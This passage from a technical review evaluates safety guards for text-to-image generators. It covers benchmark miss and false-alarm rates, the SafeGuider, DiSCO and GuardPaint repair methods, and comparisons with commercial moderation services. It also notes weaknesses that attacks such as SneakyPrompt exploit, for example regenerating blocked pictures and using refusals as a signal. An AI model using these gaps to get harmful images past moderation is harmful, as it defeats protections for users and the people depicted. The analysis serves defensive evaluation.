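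GPT-4o did far better than anything else. Its false positive rate is surprisingly low, given that the same model flagged 54.8% of harmless prompts when it had only a written policy, possibly because the pictures were unusually clear-cut. The team discarded 40% of the pictures made from harmless prompts, and if those were the doubtful ones, the test was easier than real use.

Even GPT-4o missed 13.6% of the harmful pictures, and a user whose picture is blocked can generate another. If the attempts were independent, a user who made five would get at least one harmful picture through 52% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a checker that blocks one picture from a prompt will usually block similar ones.

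Helff and colleagues report 0.075 seconds per picture for their smallest LlavaGuard model and a speed that implies roughly 0.3 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version tested here. The 12.6 seconds may therefore reflect how Jin and colleagues ran the model more than the model itself. The reported accuracy of 72.8% also doesn't match the other two rates unless the test left out some harmful pictures, perhaps because the program couldn't parse the model's answers.

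### How much the policies explain

The test labels follow the benchmark's nine categories, which include disinformation and copyright. No commercial service in the table covers all nine for images, so each low figure is partly due to differences between the service's policy and the benchmark's, rather than to poor recognition. Jin and colleagues give no image results by category, but the mix of prompts allows a rough estimate.

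About 14% of the ordinary harmful prompts in their collection are sexual. If the sample also included the collection's 2,000 adversarial prompts, which are sexual too, the share would be about 44%. Azure's service checks only for sexual content and flagged 21.4% of the harmful pictures, so it may have caught nearly all the sexual ones or only about half, depending on whether the adversarial prompts were included. In either case, the 21.4% figure reflects the service's narrow scope more than its ability to recognise nudity.

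The same explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's service, which covers both sexual content and physical harm. Together these make up at least 24% of the prompts. If the images had a similar mix, the service, which flagged 4.0% of them, caught at most one in six of the images within its scope.

The AUROC supports this. A service that ranked that 24% perfectly and gave all other pictures random scores would have an AUROC of about 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62. OpenAI's was 0.504, hardly better than chance, so lower thresholds would mostly have added false alarms, unlike in the text test.

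A fault in the set-up could also explain such a low AUROC, as with Llama Guard 3 in the text test. Helff and colleagues independently judged omni-moderation to be weak on images, so a fault is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, they were promoting a competing guard. A retest with results for each category would settle the question.

GPT-4o may have had an advantage over the other checkers. In the text test, Jin and colleagues gave it their own nine policy definitions. If they did the same here, it was the only checker certain to have the definitions behind the labels. LlavaGuard can also take a new policy, but its default policy has no category for copyright or disinformation, which account for between a seventh and a fifth of the prompts.

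Results from Li and colleagues show that a checker's score depends heavily on the labels used in the test. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.912 in the test above, but only 0.555 on UnsafeBench and 0.470 on their own set of toxic pictures, where a checker also had to name the right category. LlavaGuard scored 0 on their privacy pictures, most likely because its default policy doesn't mention privacy.

### Photorealism and artistic nudity

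Whether a picture does harm can depend on how realistic it looks. A cartoon of a politician in handcuffs is satire, but a photorealistic version could pass as news. A checker that only looks for forbidden content would treat the two alike, because they show the same person and event. A tool that detects AI-generated pictures wouldn't help, because every picture from the generator is AI-generated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves deepfakes largely unexplored.

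How realistic an image is also affects how well a checker recognises its content. LlavaGuard's training images came from SMID and web searches, while the benchmark in the previous section used only generated images. Generated images include styles and strange combinations that are rare in photographs, and this difference may explain some of LlavaGuard's misses.

Whether a checker should block artistic nudity depends mostly on what the operator wants. Safety Checker measures how close a picture is to concepts such as nudity and can't make an exception for a life drawing. LlavaGuard's policy treats nudity and sexual content as separate categories, so an operator can allow one and forbid the other. But a policy that permits nudity in art still requires the model to distinguish art from other images, and a generator will produce pornography in the style of an oil painting if prompted. ImageGuard's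 F1 of 0.93 on sexual pictures is its best result in any toxic category, but that score covers all sexual pictures and doesn't measure performance on paintings separately.

### Real people

Safety Checker has no category for real people, and it blocked a picture of Trump in a swimsuit only by accident. Pictures of real people are hard for any checker to judge because the harm often depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the person agreed to it.

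Checkers can be trained to recognise famous faces. ImageGuard, trained on labelled examples, had an F1 of 0.875 on public figures. On the wider privacy group, which also includes identity documents and intellectual property, GPT-4o scored 0.356 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.552. Private people are much harder to protect, because a checker cannot identify the face in a nude picture as someone's classmate. A rule against all realistic nudity would protect the classmate without identifying anyone, but it would also block many harmless pictures.

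### Text and documents inside the picture

Recent generators can draw readable text, so they can produce fake bank records, forged certificates and posters with dangerous medical advice. These pictures can be harmful without looking violent or sexual. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this functional visual harm, meaning harm that comes from what a picture helps someone do. They tested checkers on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types.

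| Checker | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged the benchmark's harmful and harmless pictures at practically the same rate. Neither its categories nor LlavaGuard's default ones include fraud or forgery, so the results again partly reflect a difference between their policies and the benchmark's. But the general policy given to GPT-5.4 covered all the benchmark's risk areas, and the model still missed more than a third of the harmful pictures.

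The best result came from splitting the question into smaller checks. For each of five harmful uses, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority, the method checks whether the picture contains the relevant content, whether that content would do substantial harm, and whether the visual presentation supports the harm. It also checks for a harmless context, such as a clear warning. The method classifies the picture as unsafe if all three conditions hold for at least one use and there is no harmless context. It needed an average of 1.57 model calls per picture. It also worked with a much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, which flagged 80.4%.

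Zhu and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the method around the same five uses, which gives the method an advantage over the other checkers. The false positive rate of zero comes from only 200 harmless pictures, so the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when given the prompt as well as the image. A forged receipt may look like any other receipt, but the request often reveals what it is for. However, giving the checker the prompt lets the user influence the verdict through wording, which checking the image alone was supposed to prevent. The test prompts mostly stated their purpose, so the gain could be much smaller with prompts that hide it.

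## Guards that change the request instead of refusing it

Most of the guards described so far block the prompt or black out the picture when they find a problem. Qi and colleagues object that this punishes people whose wording was careless rather than malicious. Someone who asks for a battle scene and includes one word that triggers the guard gets no picture, and may not know which word caused the refusal.

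A refusal also shows an attacker that the guard fired. SneakyPrompt, which finds its wording by trial and error, can use each refusal as a signal to try something else. A guard that always returns a picture doesn't give this signal, but the attacker can still check whether the attempt worked by looking at the picture or running a nudity detector on it. This argument is therefore weaker than the one about careless users.

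A guard can change a request, rather than refuse it, so that it produces an acceptable picture. Researchers have tried deleting words from the prompt, adding a learned vector to it, rewriting or extending it, and painting over part of the picture during generation.

### Deleting words from the prompt

When SafeGuider's recogniser gives a prompt a safety score of 0.5 or lower, a second step searches for a safer version:

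1. The search removes each token in turn and scores what is left. The more the safety score rises, the more that token contributed to the problem.
2. It ranks the tokens by this effect and starts a beam search, a method that follows only a few promising options at a time. Here it keeps the six best sets of remaining tokens and tries further removals, to a depth of 25.
3. It also measures how close each shortened prompt is to the original, using the cosine similarity of their end-of-sequence embeddings, e′ and e:

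   similarity = (e′ · e) / (‖e′‖ · ‖e‖)

4. It looks for a version with a safety score above 0.8 and a similarity above 0.5, and the generator draws from that version's embedding.

Suppose a user asks for "a knight with gory wounds resting under an oak tree, storybook illustration". With invented scores, the search might go like this:

| Version of the prompt | Safety | Similarity | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
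| Original | 0.20 | 1.00 | No |
| Without "knight" | 0.23 | 0.72 | No |
| Without "gory" | 0.45 | 0.90 | No |
| Without "wounds" | 0.52 | 0.88 | No |
| Without "gory" and "wounds" | 0.91 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Only "oak tree" | 0.98 | 0.41 | No |

No single removal is enough, so the search has to try combinations. A 20-token prompt has over a million subsets, too many to check in practice. If each round removes one more token, keeping only six sets limits the search to about 120 versions per round. The similarity threshold stops the search from deleting nearly everything, which would make the prompt safe but no longer useful.

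The accepted version is "a knight with resting under an oak tree", but the broken grammar probably matters little, because the generator only needs the embedding. A bigger limitation is that the search can delete words but not replace them, for example by swapping the wounds for a bandage.

The similarity measure also penalises thorough repairs, because it compares each candidate with the original embedding, which contains the forbidden content. This matters little for the knight prompt, which has plenty of harmless context. But a symbol injection prompt may contain no harmless request, and then it is unclear what the search should preserve.

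### What SafeGuider's repairs leave behind

Qi and colleagues measured the repairs with the nudity removal rate, the percentage of explicit content that a defence removes according to the detector NudeNet. SafeGuider removed 81.7% to 93.3%, depending on the prompt set. For other harms, measured with Q16, it removed 93.0% to 96.2%.

These rates look less impressive when compared with refusal. The table compares the share of prompts that the recogniser missed with the share of nudity left after repair. If SafeGuider simply refused the prompts it recognised as unsafe, only the missed ones would reach the generator.

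| Prompt set | Prompts missed by the recogniser | Nudity left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| META, sexual | 2.05% | 13.39% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| I2P, sexual | 5.48% | 16.67% |
| SneakyPrompt | 2.78% | 11.48% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | 0.01% | 18.29% |
| P4D | 0.46% | 17.43% |

The comparison is rough, because one column counts prompts and the other counts detected nudity, some of which may be false detections, but the gap is large. The recogniser caught practically every Ring-A-Bell prompt, so refusing those prompts would have stopped almost all of the nudity, but more than a sixth of it remained after the repair.

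The 1.84% success rate in the adaptive tests on P4D counted only prompts that got past the recogniser. The full system also returns a picture for prompts that the recogniser catches, and on P4D those pictures account for most of the remaining nudity, so attacks presumably succeed more often against the full system. An attacker could also look for prompts that stay harmful after the repair.

Changing a request can still work better than refusing it if the guard that makes the change is better at recognising unsafe content. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, which blocks flagged images, removed only 54.6% to 81.0% of nudity on the same six sets. Changing the request also makes false alarms less harmful, since the user gets a slightly altered picture instead of none.

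SafeGuider added an average of about 11.9 seconds per prompt to a generation time of 65 seconds. When Qi and colleagues ran the search on every prompt, it added 22.6 seconds, while the recogniser alone added 0.04 seconds. A user with a flagged prompt therefore probably waits longer than the average delay, and other users hardly notice the guard.

### Adding a learned safety word

*PromptGuard* (2025), which a security journal published in 2026, avoids the search. It is modelled on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Image generators have no equivalent, so training produces a "pseudoword", a vector that works like a word in the prompt but isn't a real word. Training adjusts this vector until including it in the prompt steers the picture away from unsafe content.

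The method needs no extra model when the service runs and does not change the denoising steps. *PromptGuard* reports that the method is 3.8 times more efficient than earlier moderation methods. In a comparison with eight other defences, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures to as low as 5.84% according to a classifier with several harm categories, and 6.18% according to a vision-language guard. This close agreement is reassuring because image checkers can perform badly on unfamiliar pictures.

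A pseudoword added to every prompt doesn't depend on a recogniser to catch the bad ones. But it can also affect harmless pictures, whereas SafeGuider leaves prompts unchanged if they pass its first step. *DiSCO* points out that soft prompts of this kind also require access to the text encoder, as do guards that read the embedding.

### Rewriting and extending the prompt

A language model can rewrite the prompt in ordinary words, as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did through ChatGPT. Unlike SafeGuider's search, it can replace the knight's wounds with dented armour and keep the sentence grammatical. Zhao, Chen and colleagues presented one such system, VALOR, at the AAAI conference in 2026. It doesn't depend on a particular image generator.

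According to *DiSCO*, such rewriters often neutralise openly unsafe requests. However, a rewriter that sees only text has the same blind spot as a text checker.

DiSCO's own method judges pictures instead. It starts only after an image checker has found the first picture unsafe, and then looks for a short addition to the prompt that makes the result safer. As preparation, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the same generator. For each flagged prompt, the language model Llama 3 8B then proposes ways to continue the prompt, one token at a time. The generator draws a rough picture for each proposal in only four denoising steps, and CLIP compares that picture with the labelled ones:

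J = (1 − λ) · average cos(x, safe) − λ · average cos(x, unsafe)

Here x is CLIP's encoding of the rough picture, the averages run over eight randomly chosen pictures from each group, and λ is normally 0.5. Suppose one addition gives a similarity of 0.70 to the safe pictures and 0.60 to the unsafe ones, so J is 0.05. Another gives 0.66 and 0.40, so J is 0.13. The second addition is better because it makes the rough picture much less similar to the unsafe pictures and only slightly less similar to the safe ones.

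The search keeps the four best additions at each step and tries four continuations of each. The first step has only one starting point, so 12 steps require 4 + 11 × 16 = 180 rough pictures.

The tests used four attacks on eight systems, four plain generators and four with a built-in defence. On average, the share of prompts that produced nudity, according to NudeNet, fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. It fell from 67.1% to 46.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 40.7% to 22.1% on Flux. The method worked better on top of another defence. With the erasure method ESD, for example, the rate fell from 11.7% to 4.8%.

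An ablation suggests that the search contributes less than one would infer from these numbers. Of 340 prompts that had produced unsafe pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 63.1% still did so after DiSCO, compared with 73.2% after a random addition with no search. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding random text and generating the picture again.

DiSCO compares even less favourably with refusal than SafeGuider does. It runs only after a checker has flagged a picture as unsafe, and in these tests that checker was NudeNet, which also judged the final result. Blocking the flagged pictures would therefore have reduced the measured rate from 32.9% to zero. DiSCO's 18.8% is an improvement only over showing users the original pictures.

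The search is also slow, taking 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt. If 1% of prompts were flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this would add about 0.7 seconds to the average request, which otherwise takes 2.8 seconds. On Flux, one search uses about as much computing power as generating 190 ordinary pictures, so someone could waste a lot of a service's capacity by deliberately sending prompts that trigger it.

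The additions sometimes change the subject of the image. *DiSCO* reports that the search occasionally adds things that are common in the training data, such as animals or the Minions film characters, and that these can dominate the image. One of the published additions includes the phrase "with no people", which is effective at preventing nudity but conflicts with a request for a portrait.

### Repairing the picture while it forms

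Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, leave the prompt alone and repair the unsafe part of the picture before the generator finishes. The picture only becomes recognisable after about 70% to 80% of the denoising process, so the recommended setting checks just the last two steps. At each check:

1. A small image model, the auditor, looks at the unfinished picture and estimates whether it contains nudity or violence, and where.
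2. If the auditor finds a problem, GuardPaint marks the area with the highest risk.
3. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, produces five possible repairs.
4. The auditor scores the repairs, and the best acceptable one goes back into the unfinished picture.

An early version of the inpainting model learned to fill the marked area with plain blue, and later versions smudged it. Dhoot and colleagues added penalties for such shortcuts until the model learned to paint clothing instead.

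The score for each repair, slightly simplified, is:

u = max(S − S₀ − 0.01, 0) · [P passes] · [F passes] · B

S is the safety of the repaired picture, and S₀ is the safety of the unrepaired one. P measures visual quality, and F measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Each bracket is 1 if the measure inside it reaches its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. B is a further weight between 0 and 1, which the main paper describes as confidence that the repair suppressed the unsafe content.

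Suppose the unrepaired picture has a safety score of 0.30. A repair that raises the safety score to 0.90 but makes the picture no longer match the prompt scores 0. One that raises it to 0.60, passes both thresholds and has a B of 0.8 scores (0.60 − 0.30 − 0.01) × 0.8 ≈ 0.23, so GuardPaint uses it. The formula only requires a repair to make the picture safer, so the repaired picture may still be unsafe. If all five repairs score 0, the generator continues with the unsafe original.

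This happens fairly often. In a small test with ten adversarial prompts per generator and up to five corrections, GuardPaint accepted a repair in 62.5% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, about 84% on three other generators and 100% on Flux. Dhoot and colleagues call the rule a "non-regression guard" because it prevents a bad repair from spoiling the picture. That priority makes sense for a photo editor, but a safety system should probably stop when it detects an unsafe picture it can't fix.

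The auditor also has to detect the problem first. On held-out images, it detected 89% of the violent ones but only 78% of those with nudity, and it has no categories for anything else.

The main results compare attack success rates with and without GuardPaint:

| Generator and attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
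| SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| Flux, SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| Flux, MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The gains are clear on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but small on some newer generators. The paper wrongly describes the drop from 5.25% to 3.92% as a reduction to "near zero".

The figures without GuardPaint are also a doubtful baseline. Dhoot and colleagues took them from JailbreakDiffBench instead of running the generators, and describe them as results for undefended models. But Jin and colleagues reported the 8.25% for DACA for a pipeline that already had a prompt checker and an image checker. If the GuardPaint runs didn't include the same two checkers, the systems being compared differ in more than GuardPaint, and it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the repairs.

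On a professional graphics card, each check that leads to a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on the older generators and about 20 seconds on Flux. When an attack succeeds on a newer generator, the remaining generation steps have sometimes drawn over part of the repair, leaving a blurred or incoherent patch. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the auditor could design prompts to fool it, and they leave this threat unaddressed.

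### Silent repair

A repair that works can still give users something they didn't ask for. Suppose someone requests an anti-war poster with a wounded soldier. If the guard removes the wound, the result could look like a recruitment poster. One of the showcase prompts in *GuardPaint* asks for a painting of a nude Greek marble statue, although the team's labelling rules count classical art with nudity as safe. An art student who received a clothed statue without explanation might reasonably conclude that the generator was bad at statues, and keep rewording a request that would never work.

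A service could avoid this confusion by telling the user what it changed. This would be easy with SafeGuider, since the deleted words are known. The message would also inform attackers, but they can work out most of this without it. Careless users would learn which word to avoid, and since they are the main reason for repairing prompts, the case for telling users seems stronger.

Incomplete repairs are the more serious problem, but the service can simply run an image checker on the repaired picture and refuse if the checker finds it unsafe. Repair would then give the user an extra chance to get a picture before a refusal. In DiSCO's test on the 340 prompts, the service would have refused 63.1% of them after a wait of over a minute and returned a picture for the rest. That is a modest benefit for so much computing, though prompts from careless users are probably easier to repair than those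 from attacks.

A guard shouldn't try to turn every unsafe request into a safe one. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a child or a named classmate, deleting the sexual words and returning an ordinary portrait is a poor response, even if the portrait is harmless. The operator would do better to refuse and investigate the account.

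## How research guards compare with commercial moderation services

To refuse or repair a harmful request, an operator first has to recognise it as harmful, either by installing a research guard or by sending the prompt to a commercial moderation service. Three papers allow some comparison between the two, but their results appear to conflict. In one, OpenAI's service comes fairly close to the best research guard. In another, it misses nine in ten prompts of one kind. In the third, it ranks prompts better than any other checker but flags fewer than half of the harmful ones.

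### The three sets of results

Yang and colleagues compared GuardT2I with three services on six sets of adversarial prompts. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

| Prompt set | GuardT2I | OpenAI | Amazon Comprehend | Azure Content Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86 | 98.50 | 97.09 | 81.89 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86 | 73.02 | 97.33 | 90.66 |
| I2P, sexual | 93.05 | 91.93 | 69.67 | 55.04 |
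| I2P, all themes | 92.56 | 84.60 | 70.50 | 54.25 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.91 | 99.35 | 98.76 | 99.42 |
| P4D | 98.36 | 95.68 | 91.51 | 81.90 |
| Average, as published | 96.77 | 91.51 | 87.48 | 77.19 |

GuardT2I scores higher than OpenAI's moderation service on five of the six test sets, and OpenAI's service scores slightly higher on SneakyPrompt. The paper's text gives GuardT2I's average as 98.36%, but that is its P4D score. The table also seems to contain a misprint, since OpenAI's six scores average 90.51, not 91.51, but neither error changes the ranking.

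OpenAI's moderation service trails GuardT2I mostly because of its low score on MMA-Diffusion. On the other five sets, its average AUROC is 94.0, against 96.3 for GuardT2I. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop on MMA-Diffusion to the service's fixed decision boundaries, but AUROC doesn't depend on where the boundary is. More likely, the model was trained on little text made of half-meaningless tokens.

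GuardT2I's lead over the commercial services is less consistent in the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. GuardT2I averages 19.26% and OpenAI's service 27.55%, but OpenAI's has a lower rate on SneakyPrompt and P4D, and Amazon's has a lower rate on MMA-Diffusion. The paper claims that GuardT2I's rate is 89.23% lower than the best competitor's average, but the averages in its table give a reduction of about 30%.

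Qi and colleagues instead counted how many adversarial prompts each checker let through, and how many harmless captions it blocked.

| Prompts | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon | NSFW-Text-Classifier | GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META, sexual: missed | 96.87% | 83.02% | 86.00% | 37.88% | 26.33% |
| META, other harms: missed | 99.16% | 78.56% | 82.00% | 37.00% | 31.24% |
| I2P, sexual: missed | 91.00% | 82.00% | 85.00% | 25.00% | 25.46% |
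| I2P, other harms: missed | 97.41% | 85.23% | 89.00% | 47.71% | 33.68% |
| SneakyPrompt: missed | 33.00% | 19.00% | 24.00% | 6.67% | 6.50% |
| MMA-Diffusion: missed | 30.34% | 15.45% | 13.00% | 3.37% | 17.70% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual: missed | 25.93% | 2.06% | 25.00% | 1.65% | 0.82% |
| P4D: missed | 70.18% | 35.32% | 63.00% | 14.68% | 11.01% |
| Conceptual Captions: blocked | 1.00% | 2.00% | 4.00% | 29.40% | 72.83% |
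| COCO captions: blocked | 1.00% | 0.15% | 1.25% | 35.13% | 47.66% |

The services miss most of the readable attacks in META and I2P, but they hardly ever block a caption. GuardT2I catches far more attacks, but it also blocks about half of one harmless set and almost three quarters of the other, which would make it unusable in a public service. Only SafeGuider, the guard the paper presents, does well at both catching attacks and allowing harmless prompts, subject to the earlier reservations about caption-based tests.

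The third set of results comes from the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, which included none of the guards that read the prompt embedding. OpenAI's omni-moderation had the best AUROC in that benchmark (0.933) but flagged only 43.8% of the harmful prompts.

### Good ranking, strict threshold

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their use of different measures. Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.93% for OpenAI's service on sexual prompts from I2P, while Qi and colleagues report that it missed 91.00% of them. Both results can be true if the service generally scores harmful prompts higher than safe ones but sets its threshold too high to flag most of the harmful ones.

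OpenAI's service shows the same pattern on P4D, with an AUROC of 95.68% in one paper but 70.18% of prompts missed in the other. The third paper's comparison with NSFW-Text-Classifier shows it too. The two checkers have nearly the same AUROC (0.933 and 0.923), but the open classifier flags almost twice as many harmful prompts as OpenAI's service and about a hundred times as many harmless ones. The main difference between these products seems to be where their makers set the threshold.

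The threshold may explain OpenAI's misses in the SafeGuider paper, but this is an inference, since the paper reports no AUROC for the services. It would be easy to check, because OpenAI's service returns its scores along with the flag. By contrast, Azure AI Content Safety reports a whole-number severity from 0 to 7 for each category, according to *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026), which ran both current services on their default settings. Azure customers can therefore adjust the threshold only in coarse steps.

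### What the rates mean in practice

Suppose an image service receives 100,000 prompts and 1% of them are harmful. This gives 1,000 harmful prompts and 99,000 harmless ones. At the rates that Jin and colleagues measured, OpenAI's flag would catch 0.4383 × 1,000 ≈ 438 harmful prompts and raise 0.0014 × 99,000 ≈ 139 false alarms. The same calculation for some of the other checkers gives:

| Checker | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful |
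|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 438 | 139 | 76% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 324 | 238 | 58% |
| DiffGuard (probably the small version) | 635 | 2,198 | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini, policy with examples | 766 | 6,613 | 10% |
| Google text moderation | 759 | 9,534 | 7% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 835 | 14,474 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, policy only | 908 | 54,262 | 2% |

Replacing OpenAI's flag with NSFW-Text-Classifier would catch 397 more harmful prompts but refuse 14,335 more harmless ones, or about 36 for each additional harmful prompt caught. Few companies would accept that ratio to block mild nudity, though some might to block child abuse imagery.

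The estimate of 139 false alarms is uncertain because it is based on only 14 flagged prompts out of 10,000 harmless ones (0.14%), and the benchmark's prompts were unusually benign. Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's service blocked 1% of captions. At that rate, it would raise 990 false alarms, and only 31% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

GuardT2I also raises many false alarms when set to catch most harmful prompts. Based on the averages from Yang and colleagues, catching 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts would produce about 19,100 false alarms with GuardT2I and about 27,300 with OpenAI's service. GuardT2I does better, but a public service could not use either setting.

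### GuardT2I in other hands

So many false alarms on harmless captions are surprising for a guard whose decoder learned from captions. Its miss rates suggest that Qi and colleagues did not run it with far too strict a threshold. The table compares these miss rates with those in the guard's own paper, where the threshold allowed 5% false positives, and in the later test of CSTI, the detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, which also fixed the false-positive rate at 5%.

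| Prompts | GuardT2I's own paper | SafeGuider's paper | CSTI's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt: missed | 9.9% | 6.5% | Not tested |
| MMA-Diffusion: missed | 10.2% | 17.7% | 44.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell: missed | 3.2% | 0.8% | 16.3% |
| P4D: missed | 8.8% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
| I2P, sexual: missed | 26.4% | 25.5% | 49.9% |
| Harmless prompts: blocked | 5% | 48% and 73% | 5% |

The miss rates in the first two columns are close, whereas a much stricter threshold would have lowered all of them. Apparently the guard treated the attacks much the same in both, and the difference between the columns came from the harmless prompts. In the third column, the testers adjusted the threshold until the guard blocked only 5% of their 300 harmless prompts, and about half of the MMA-Diffusion, P4D and I2P attacks got through.

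A plausible explanation is that GuardT2I's similarity scores for harmless prompts depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. Yang and colleagues don't name the set of harmless prompts behind their 5% figure. If it came from the same caption collection as the training data, those prompts would have been unusually easy for the decoder to reproduce. This is a guess, but it fits the published false alarms on rare words.

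The first column of the comparison gives attack success rates, but the paper doesn't define success for this test. If only prompts that led to an unsafe picture counted as successes, GuardT2I missed more prompts than these rates show. The other two columns come from teams promoting their own guards, who had little reason to tune GuardT2I carefully.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* also tested violent prompts, for which GuardT2I's published word list has no entries. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at a 5% false positive rate, GuardT2I caught 25.1% of violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell and 17.7% of those from I2P. Its average over both kinds of harm was 39.9%, slightly below Latent Guard's 40.3%. By contrast, GuardT2I's own paper reports an AUROC above 90% for every theme it plots. The difference suggests that sexual content accounts for much of the guard's success.

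The same paper used 1,600 prompts from OVERT, a collection of harmless requests that deliberately resemble forbidden ones. GuardT2I blocked 32.5% of them when reading Stable Diffusion 1.4's embeddings and 26.1% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. NSFW-Text-Classifier blocked 38.4%. CSTI blocked only 5.3% and 8.3% with the same two models, but the team had first adapted it, like the other trainable methods, on 200 prompts from OVERT. The result is therefore better evidence of the value of such examples than of how CSTI would do without them. The paper includes no commercial service, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's rate of false alarms would stay low on these prompts.

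### Which version of the service

The three teams probably didn't test the same OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues list five categories of harm and cite documentation from 2023, so they almost certainly used the older text-moderation model. Jin and colleagues used omni-moderation. Qi and colleagues just call the service OpenAI Moderation.

The results on MMA-Diffusion fit this reading. The service caught 69.7% of these prompts in the SafeGuider paper and 70.7% in the benchmark, which suggests that both teams may have tested the same model. Catching 70% at a false positive rate of 0.14% would give an AUROC of about 0.85 even if the model ranked all remaining prompts at random, but GuardT2I's paper reports 0.73. Either the older model was worse at these attacks, or it gave that paper's harmless prompts unusually high scores.

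A change of version can't explain all the differences in results, though. All three papers cite Azure Content Moderator, yet it caught 84.6% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts in the SafeGuider paper and 63.0% in the benchmark. The service returns three scores and a recommendation for human review, which the two teams may have turned into verdicts differently.

### Misses by category

Jin and colleagues also report the share of harmful prompts that each checker caught in each category. The last two rows pool their figures into one rate for the 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts and one for the 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion.

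| Category | OpenAI | Azure | Google | NSFW-Text-Classifier | GPT-4o mini, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.7% | 45.9% | 71.4% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| Hate | 51.3% | 23.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| Physical harm | 50.3% | 29.8% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| Abuse | 23.9% | 35.2% | 93.4% | 90.6% | 97.7% |
| Shocking content | 15.6% | 4.7% | 55.4% | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| Disinformation | 15.6% | 2.6% | 63.8% | 76.0% | 65.1% |
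| Illegal activity | 11.6% | 5.0% | 93.2% | 64.7% | 88.4% |
| Copyright | 5.1% | 1.3% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 56.2% |
| Harassment | 3.5% | 16.5% | 84.8% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
| All ordinary harmful prompts | 29.9% | 17.4% | 73.7% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion prompts | 70.1% | 60.5% | 80.2% | 95.9% | 93.2% |

Copyright and disinformation are Azure's two weakest categories, and copyright is among OpenAI's weakest, as expected, since neither service has a category for them. Leaving both out raises OpenAI's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts only from about 30% to 35%, and leaving out shocking content and illegal activity as well raises it to 47%. Missing categories therefore explain only part of the low rate. OpenAI's service still misses about half of the prompts for physical harm and hate, which OpenAI says it covers.

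OpenAI's lowest score is for harassment, another category that the service has. This may be partly because a description of a picture differs from abusive text. But Google's service caught 84.8% of the same prompts, so a general-purpose text classifier can flag them, although Google's also flags far more harmless prompts than OpenAI's does.

Every checker in the table caught a larger share of the adversarial prompts than of the ordinary ones, partly because the MMA-Diffusion prompts are all sexual and most of these checkers are relatively good at detecting sexual content. OpenAI's service caught 69.7% of the ordinary sexual prompts and 70.1% of the adversarial ones, so disguising the prompts did not help the attacker here. Excluding the adversarial prompts, its overall true positive rate drops from 43.8% to about 30%. The lower figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to block gore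 or hate as well as nudity.

MMA-Diffusion also provides a version of its prompts with the non-dictionary words removed, and all five checkers caught fewer of these than of the originals. GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 98.5% to 87.9%, while the rate for OpenAI's service fell only from 70.7% to 69.5%. Some checkers apparently respond to the non-dictionary words themselves, which would help little against an attack written in fluent language.

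### How many I2P prompts are harmful

GuardT2I and SafeGuider have some of their largest leads over the commercial services on I2P, so I2P's contents matter. Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 of its prompts, assigning one category to each.

| New label | Prompts | Share of I2P |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or irrelevant | 1,708 | 36.3% |
| Copyright | 1,651 | 35.1% |
| Disinformation | 482 | 10.2% |
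| Shocking content | 372 | 7.9% |
| Illegal activity | 208 | 4.4% |
| Sexual content | 122 | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 114 | 2.4% |
| Hate, harassment and abuse | 46 | 1.0% |

Under the new labels, more than a third of the prompts in I2P were harmless or unrelated to image safety. Another third fell under copyright, a category the original labels didn't include. By these labels, a service with no rules on copyright or disinformation should allow about 82% of I2P.

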